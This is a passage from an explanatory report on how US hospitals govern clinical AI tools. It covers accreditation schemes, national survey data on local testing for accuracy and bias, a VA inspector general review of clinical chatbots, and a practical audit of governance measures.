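|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission certification | A health care organisation's use of AI | Joint Commission reviewers | First organisation certified in July 2026 |
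| URAC accreditation | Developers and users of AI, on separate tracks | URAC | First three accreditations in August 2026 |
| Radiology accreditation | AI in radiology facilities | American College of Radiology | Pilot planned for 2027 |
| ARCH-AI | AI in radiology facilities | The facility itself | Open since 2024 |
| Consumer Technology Association standard | Predictive AI products before sale | The developer itself | Use unknown |

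URAC, the Joint Commission's most direct competitor, has accredited health care organisations for 35 years and launched its AI accreditation in September 2025. About 10 organisations, including academic medical centres, signed up in the first few months, according to Fierce Healthcare. *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026) lists the first three to finish as Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx, none of which is an academic medical centre.

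The Consumer Technology Association's standard is the only one in the table that applies to products, but it doesn't cover generative AI or scribes. CHAI promoted a national network of laboratories to check AI tools, but Fierce Healthcare reports that this plan is no longer being pursued. For many tools, especially those the FDA doesn't regulate, the hospital's own test may therefore still be the only independent one.

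### Whether certification improves practice

The main doubt about certification is that hospitals earn it for their documents. A policy review would confirm that a hospital has a committee, a training course and a monitoring plan, but it would not reveal that the hospital's alarm misses two-thirds of sepsis cases, as Epic's old model did at Michigan Medicine.

Those who run the schemes reply that they examine practice as well as paperwork. URAC's chief executive, Shawn Griffin, told Fierce Healthcare that URAC looks at the quality of an organisation's programme, not at a tool's code, and that independent review is a higher standard than published advice. Klein makes a similar case for the Joint Commission's interviews, which he thinks reveal whether people use a tool responsibly as well as whether the hospital introduced it responsibly.

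The interviews answer part of the objection because they can reveal problems that no document would, such as a nurse never having heard of an alarm that the registry lists as "in use". But nurses can't tell a reviewer how many cases an alarm has missed. Reviewers could close much of this gap by asking for the latest local results for each tool they trace, and for an example of poor results leading the hospital to change or stop a tool.

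Certification may also favour large health systems, which can assign staff to prepare for it. Stanford's audit of two models took 115 hours. At that rate, if preparing for certification took 300 hours, a hospital could audit about five models in the same time. A large system may be able to do both, but a hospital with two reviewers might have to choose, and its patients would probably gain more from the audits. The first certificate went to Hackensack Meridian, New Jersey's largest network, but this is weak evidence that certification favours large systems, because it is only one case and the network had spent years on its governance.

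Joint Commission leaders say they designed the certification for everyone from major health systems to small rural clinics (Olsen, 2026, *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*). The 2025 guidance partly supports this, because a hospital does not need a separate AI team and can use its existing quality, safety and compliance groups for monitoring.

A voluntary scheme also tends to attract organisations that already do well, so certified hospitals may have better governance even if certification did not improve it. Griffin acknowledges that few organisations seek accreditation unless regulators require it, and that regulators are reluctant to require it when few organisations have it. More than 20 states have asked URAC about its programme, and the Affordable Care Act sets a precedent by requiring accreditation for health plans sold on its insurance exchanges. If states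 required AI accreditation, it would reach weaker hospitals, but more applicants would aim only to meet the minimum standard.

CHAI's members include technology companies and start-ups as well as health systems and patient groups. Hospitals might also consider, then, that some of the organisations that helped to shape the guidance sell the tools it covers. These companies have useful technical knowledge but little reason to favour requirements that would make their products harder to sell. The Joint Commission could make its certificate more informative by publishing how many applicants fail and which faults its reviewers find most often.

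A hospital that isn't ready to apply can run its own tracer. Someone from internal audit could pick a high-risk tool from the registry, ask for its contract, test results and monitoring records, and then spend an hour on a ward with the people who are supposed to use it.

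## Judging whether the governance works

A tracer can show whether a hospital followed its own procedure for one tool. Judging whether such procedures work requires evidence from many hospitals, and most of the evidence researchers have collected describes hospitals' practices rather than patient outcomes.

### What hospitals say in national surveys

The best-known figures come from a study that Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, based on hospitals' answers to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey on information technology. Among the 65% of US hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data, MedTech Dive reported. Only 44% had tested them for bias, according to McDill (2025) in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*.

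These percentages appear to count only hospitals that had tested most or all of their models. Including hospitals that had tested only some or a few raises the 2023 figures to 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias. The same answers can therefore be reported as nearly three-quarters of hospitals checking for bias, or as fewer than half.

In the 2024 survey, 71% of hospitals with predictive models had tested most or all of them for accuracy, and 57% had tested most or all for bias. Both shares had risen since the earlier survey, but the shares that had tested at least some of their models barely changed, at 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. So hospitals that already tested some models extended testing to more of them, while few hospitals that did no testing started. The 2024 survey was also the first to ask about monitoring after launch, and 58% of these hospitals said they monitored most or all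 of their models.

Nearly all the improvement was in hospitals that belong to a larger system.

| Tested most or all predictive models | Independent hospitals, 2023 | Independent hospitals, 2024 | System hospitals, 2023 | System hospitals, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 44% | 41% | 66% | 76% |
| For bias | 30% | 31% | 46% | 62% |
| After launch | Not asked | 38% | Not asked | 62% |

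Only about 170 independent hospitals in the 2024 survey used predictive models, so the three-point fall in their accuracy testing could easily be due to chance, but the widening gap is much too large to be explained that way.

Local testing was also more common at hospitals with higher margins and at those that had built their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. This makes sense, because testing a model takes much the same data and staff as building one. Hospitals relying on a vendor's model are therefore less likely to check it, even though nobody designed it for their patients. Nong and colleagues suggested reasons a hospital might skip testing, including cost, a lack of technical staff, underestimating the potential harm, and a belief that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health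 Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. More money would help only with cost and staffing.

Using less predictive AI partly protects independent hospitals. In 2024, 37% of them had predictive models, compared with 86% of hospitals in systems. This protection may be weaker for generative AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed 2,203 hospitals' answers to the 2025 survey in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, were about eight percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, after allowing for size, ownership and other differences. For generative AI, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

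In 2025, 77% of hospitals used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. Richwine and colleagues say generative AI use more than doubled from 32% in 2024, but the 2024 study counted only generative AI built into the health record. On that measure, the 2025 figure is 61%, so use nearly doubled. Hospitals that used AI applied it to an average of about nine of the 16 uses listed in the survey. The study covers adoption, not testing, so it can't show whether hospitals check their AI scribes as often as they check their sepsis alarms.

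### What the answers leave out

Survey answers are self-reported by someone at the hospital, usually the chief information officer, who may be responsible for the testing. The 2024 question was what share of models the hospital had evaluated with data from "your hospital or health system". A small hospital in a system of 20 could truthfully answer "all" if a central team had tested each model on pooled data, even if few of the patients in that data were its own.

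One central test can appear in survey results as dozens of local tests, and answers from for-profit hospitals suggest that this happens. In 2023, 85% of them reported testing most or all of their models for accuracy, and the same share reported testing them for bias. At non-profit hospitals, the figures were 60% and 38%. The most likely explanation for the matching for-profit figures is that a few large chains gave one answer for many hospitals.

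The survey also didn't cover what the tests found or what the hospital did next. A hospital that found that its alarm missed most cases but left it running would give the same answer as one that switched it off. About one hospital in five didn't know whether it had tested for bias.

A hospital can have extensive formal governance and still be unclear about who is responsible for acting. Of hospitals surveyed in 2024, 74% named more than one group or person as accountable for evaluating models, and a quarter named four. Several reviewers may catch more problems than one, but each may also assume that another is checking.

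Other observers are more pessimistic than the survey respondents. Stanford Medicine (2025) quotes former FDA commissioner Robert Califf as saying that no US health system can currently validate an AI algorithm once it is in use. Taken literally, his claim is too strong, because Stanford reruns test sets when a language model changes and has clinicians check its automations' output. But the survey's "evaluation or monitoring" could mean anything from checks like these to a single look at a vendor's dashboard. A report by the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a Pittsburgh health system, and the company KLAS Research also found significant gaps in how health systems validate AI and measure its success, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *AI adoption by health systems is outpacing governance, infrastructure and strategy* (2026).

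### What interviews add

Interviewers can ask what a hospital means by "evaluation". Nong and colleagues interviewed 17 people at 13 US academic medical centres between October 2022 and January 2023. They report the findings on fairness in *Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* (2024). To avoid prompting people to give the answers they thought were expected, they left their questions about inequity until the end and noted who had already raised the subject.

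Interviewees from nine centres mentioned fairness or bias, but only four centres made it a priority in their governance. At those four, this was generally because one person cared about it, so the checks might stop when that person left.

Most of those who discussed fairness treated it as a property of the model, asking whether the training data represented all patients and whether accuracy differed by race. A few also asked what would happen to the people the model picked out. At one centre, reviewers saw that double-booking patients based on a missed-appointment model could harm those who used wheelchairs or had no transport, because the model would pick them out whatever variables it used. A model could be equally accurate for every group and still cause this harm, so the reviewers could not have found it by testing accuracy alone.

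Another centre's procedure included both kinds of question. Its data scientists looked for inputs that could stand in for race, such as a postal code. If a model performed worse for one group, they had to ask whether the group's health really differed or whether the group had received worse care. This procedure is better to copy than a general instruction to "consider equity", because an auditor can check whether somebody answered the questions.

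Even these centres were short of staff. One interviewee had about half a statistician's time, plus some of their own and a faculty member's. The same person had heard a community hospital describe using its record vendor's tools "straight out of the box" and found this "a little bit scary".

In a separate *NEJM AI* article on the interviews, the researchers classed the centres' governance as well-defined, emerging or interpersonal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance*. As the name suggests, interpersonal governance depends on particular people more than on a formal process. It can work well while those people are around, but a new department head may not know whom to ask.

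Thirteen centres are too few to show how common each type is. The researchers drew a random sample from each region but also added centres that experts recommended for their advanced use of technology, so the average centre may well have had less governance than these. Most of the interviews took place within weeks of ChatGPT's release, before hospitals had to govern it. The study is most useful for showing that a hospital's "yes" on a survey can mean anything from a required set of questions to one interested person.

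### How good the published frameworks are

Hospitals that want to improve their process can find plenty of published advice. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026) found 19 frameworks for governing AI in health systems among 10,175 records. Only six came from primary studies, which collect their own data.

Most of the 19 frameworks include validation (18), risk assessment (17) and monitoring (16), but only nine cover how to fit a tool into existing work. Their agreement is weak evidence that the advice is right, because people who write frameworks read each other's frameworks.

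Alami and colleagues scored each framework from 1 to 7 on five qualities, using an adapted standard checklist. Fourteen frameworks scored 3 or lower for the methods used to develop them, and 17 scored 3 or lower for implementability, which covers matters such as cost, obstacles and whether the approach would work elsewhere. The table gives the scores for three documents that much of the published advice to American hospitals draws on.

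| Framework | Methods | Implementability | Overall | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UW Health (Liao and colleagues) | 2 | 6 | 53% | High |
| Duke Health (Bedoya and colleagues) | 2 | 2 | 47% | Moderate |
| Duke University's white paper (Parker and colleagues) | 3 | 2 | 37% | Low |

A "high" rating is relative, because the reviewers divided the 19 frameworks into thirds by score. UW Health's framework reached the top third with barely half of the available marks. The scores also measure how well each document explains and justifies its advice, so Duke may run an excellent programme but have described its costs poorly. UW Health probably scored high for implementability because its document describes how one hospital built its committee, which other hospitals may find more useful than a list of principles.

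Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, reviewed similar material and found that most frameworks depend on the staff and money of a large academic health system. They therefore propose five levels of governance, from "initial/ad hoc" to "leading", with benchmarks in seven areas such as organisational structure, validation and monitoring. A hospital can find its present level and choose a realistic target. This suits a hospital with two reviewers better than a framework it could never complete.

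Nobody has shown that patients do better at a hospital on level 4 of the model than at one on level 2. A hospital could also rise a level by writing policies and forming committees. Until researchers test the levels against results, hospitals should treat them as a planning aid, not a grade.

### Whether patients do better

None of these surveys, interviews or reviews compares patients' outcomes at hospitals with and without AI governance. The nearest evidence is about the tools themselves. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, examined 275 publications on diagnostic, predictive and decision-support AI from 2017 to April 2026. Only 13 (4.7%) recorded workflow or process measures, 20 analysed results by patient group, and four contained a formal economic evaluation. Few discussed monitoring a model after launch in much detail.

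The exact percentages are not very reliable. Xu and colleagues used automatic rules to discard most of their more than 27,000 separate records before anyone read an abstract, so they may have missed relevant studies. But the general pattern fits the rest of the evidence. If researchers rarely measure how a tool affects care, they will find it even harder to measure what a committee adds.

A simple comparison of hospitals with strong and weak AI governance would mislead. Hospitals with strong governance tend to be larger and richer, so their patients might do better anyway. These hospitals also look harder for AI errors, so they could report more harm than hospitals that don't check for them.

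A large health system could run a fairer test by introducing the same review process at its hospitals in random order, several months apart. It could then compare each hospital's results before and after the change, using the hospitals still waiting to measure changes that were happening anyway.

If AI errors seriously harmed one patient in 2,000 and good governance halved that, the test would need about 94,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice it would need more, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. Researchers could get an answer sooner by measuring something more common, such as the share of alarms that are correct or the number of serious errors in a sample of AI-written notes. These measures are less important than injuries, but governance that can't improve them is unlikely to prevent many injuries.

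### What inspectors found at Veterans Affairs

Outside inspectors can see things that a survey would miss, because they read internal documents and question several offices about the same events. VA's independent watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), published an unusually detailed example, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). The review examined two general chatbots that VA lets staff use with patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat.

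Staff could paste a patient's details into a chatbot, ask for a draft note and copy the result into the record. The department could not measure how often they did this, so the inspectors looked at an application that two employees had built for sharing prompts. Of its 135 prompts, 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summarising care. The department did not centrally check these prompts or the text they produced.

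Meanwhile, the department was piloting an AI scribe that also drafted notes. It had classed the scribe as high-impact, so the safeguards for that class applied. Many staff were using the chatbots for much the same job without any of those safeguards. AI leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and said users were responsible for checking the results. The inspectors rejected the comparison because a search engine finds existing pages, whereas a chatbot writes new text that may go into a patient's record.

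The leaders had a reason for their approach, since federal guidance directed agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI. One leader said the aim was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". Nobody can test a general chatbot for every possible use, but the department could have tested the most popular note-writing prompts, which staff had already collected in one place.

The department's safety reporting system receives about 180,000 submissions a year, and the inspectors found no mention of AI in any of them. If AI had played a part in just one report in 10,000, a year's submissions would include 18 such cases. But the system had no category for AI, and staff had no way to identify AI-written notes afterwards, so the absence of reports is very weak evidence that AI caused no harm. The inspectors did not report a specific injury either. They cited an outside study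 in which AI-written clinical notes had a hallucination rate of 1.5%, with 44% of those errors serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

The department's safety staff had seen part of the problem. In 2025 they asked the military health agency that shares the reporting system to add AI to the system's list of causes, but got no formal decision. Their AI lead had also tried to work with the office responsible for digital health, but got only one meeting. VA OIG's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the preliminary memo published in January, reports that an informal collaboration between two officials drove the health care arm's AI work, and one of their teams had three employees.

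Changes came faster once the memo was public. The department gave the safety centre a seat on its AI assessment subcommittee, and the centre planned to add an AI category to the reporting system and train staff. This is the best evidence in the case for outside inspection, because the safety staff had already asked for similar changes without success.

The final report in June made three recommendations: define which clinical uses of the chatbots are allowed and who oversees them, consider applying the scribe's safeguards to the chatbots, and include AI in existing safety programmes. The head of the health care arm accepted the first "in principle" and the other two fully. The promised guidance will cover testing before use, monitoring, training and penalties for misuse. All three recommendations have a target date of April 2027, fifteen months after the memo, and staff can keep using the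 chatbots in the meantime. VA OIG's web page still listed the recommendations as open in July 2026.

An inspection like this shows that safeguards were missing, but not how many patients the gap affected. Because the inspectors interviewed leaders, they learned more about policy than about how a nurse or doctor checks a draft. They demonstrated a basic control when they used Copilot Chat to help go through their own evidence, using prompts that colleagues had reviewed and tested and checking the output against the original documents.

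### Tools that were stopped and tools that failed

A committee's ability to stop a tool is easier to judge from real cases than from its charter. UW Health kept one poorly performing tool from going live, and the reviewers who questioned double-booking identified a harm before it happened. Both accounts come from people inside the process, and it is unclear from the second whether the centre changed its plans.

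*From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes 18 months of AI use at a large academic hospital in Hebei Province, China. The hospital used AI to question patients before consultations, support cancer teams' decisions and help monitor drug levels. It temporarily suspended one of these three services because it was unclear who had the authority to update the service.

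Stopping the service for that reason is a good sign, because approval means little if anyone can change the tool afterwards. But Tian and colleagues don't report that the service had harmed anyone, so the case shows that the hospital could stop a tool, not that it prevented an injury. They also argue that the hospital developed its governance by dealing with problems like this one and could not have worked out all the rules beforehand. That is plausible for questions such as who may update a model, but it doesn't justify launching a model without a way to switch it off.

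Failures are harder to attribute to governance. Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases at Michigan Medicine, but that result alone doesn't show whether hospitals that used the model had reviewed it badly or not at all. Even a careful committee will sometimes approve a tool that later fails. It is fairer to judge a hospital by how long the failure lasted and who discovered it. The process seems to work if monitoring catches a fault within a week, but not if a researcher finds it by accident after six months.

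Hospitals have little reason to publish cases in which they stopped an AI tool or a tool failed. Stopping a tool may embarrass the executive who bought it, and a failure may lead a patient to sue. Published examples are therefore a poor guide to how often either happens, and a hospital will learn more by examining its own records.

### A short audit

An auditor can check the measures below without special knowledge of AI. The auditor should come from outside the AI team, because it is easy to make every measure look better without improving the governance.

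| Measure | How to check it | What it reveals | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry coverage | Search a few randomly chosen departments and count how many of the tools found are registered | Tools that missed intake | Warn departments in advance, or search only the tidy ones |
| Tools with a live owner | Ask each listed owner to confirm within two weeks | Tools nobody answers for | Name one senior person as owner of everything |
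| Overdue reviews | Use the review date set at approval | Approvals that the hospital lacks the staff to follow up | Move the date |
| Time to decision | Count from the first submission and include proposals still waiting | Delays that may push staff towards unapproved tools | Restart the clock whenever a form goes back |
| Share refused or changed | Read a year's decisions | Whether review affects anything | Count trivial changes |
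| Time from warning to pause | Count from the first report or missed threshold | Whether anyone can stop a tool | Start counting at the first meeting about it |
| High-risk tools with recent local results | Ask for the figures and their date | Whether anyone knows how the tools perform now | Test only on easy cases |

The auditor should report high-risk tools separately, because the overall figure can hide the most urgent gaps. Suppose 108 of a hospital's 120 tools, or 90%, have a current owner. If the 12 tools without one are all among the hospital's 30 high-risk tools, only 60% of the high-risk tools have an owner.

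Time to decision can also mislead if it covers only completed reviews. Suppose staff submit 40 proposals. The committee decides 30 of them in a median of 25 days and leaves the ten hardest waiting for more than six months. A report on completed reviews would show a median of 25 days. But at most 75% of all proposals were decided within 60 days, and that figure gives requesters a more accurate idea of their chances of a prompt decision.

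No single refusal rate shows that a committee is working well. A committee that refuses nothing may be approving everything automatically, or staff may be withdrawing weak proposals after an early conversation. But if one proposal in ten deserved refusal, a committee judging each on its merits would have only about a 0.2% chance of approving 60 in a row. The auditor should therefore count withdrawals too, and read a few of the changes the committee required to check whether they were substantive, such as limiting a tool to adults, or clerical, such as correcting its name on the form.

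Disagreements about the time from warning to pause will mostly be about when the warning came. Suppose a nurse reports a faulty alarm on 3 March, the owner logs the problem on 20 March, and IT switches the alarm off on 22 March. The hospital could claim that the pause took two days, but patients were exposed for 19. The auditor should also count warnings that didn't involve an injury, because the Joint Commission's guidance, as summarised by Duke-Margolis (2026), treats near misses and declining performance as safety events.

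Many hospitals will not have paused an AI tool, so they will have no real response to time. They can run a drill instead. Someone reports an invented fault at night, and the auditor times how long it takes to reach a person who could switch the tool off. If patients depend on the tool, the drill should end without switching it off.

The measures are most informative when read together. If decisions get faster while overdue reviews increase, the hospital is approving more tools than it can look after. If registry coverage falls after a new penalty for unapproved use, staff may have started hiding their tools. If every measure looks excellent but no one can produce recent results for the sepsis alarm, the auditor should ask for those results before judging the governance favourably.
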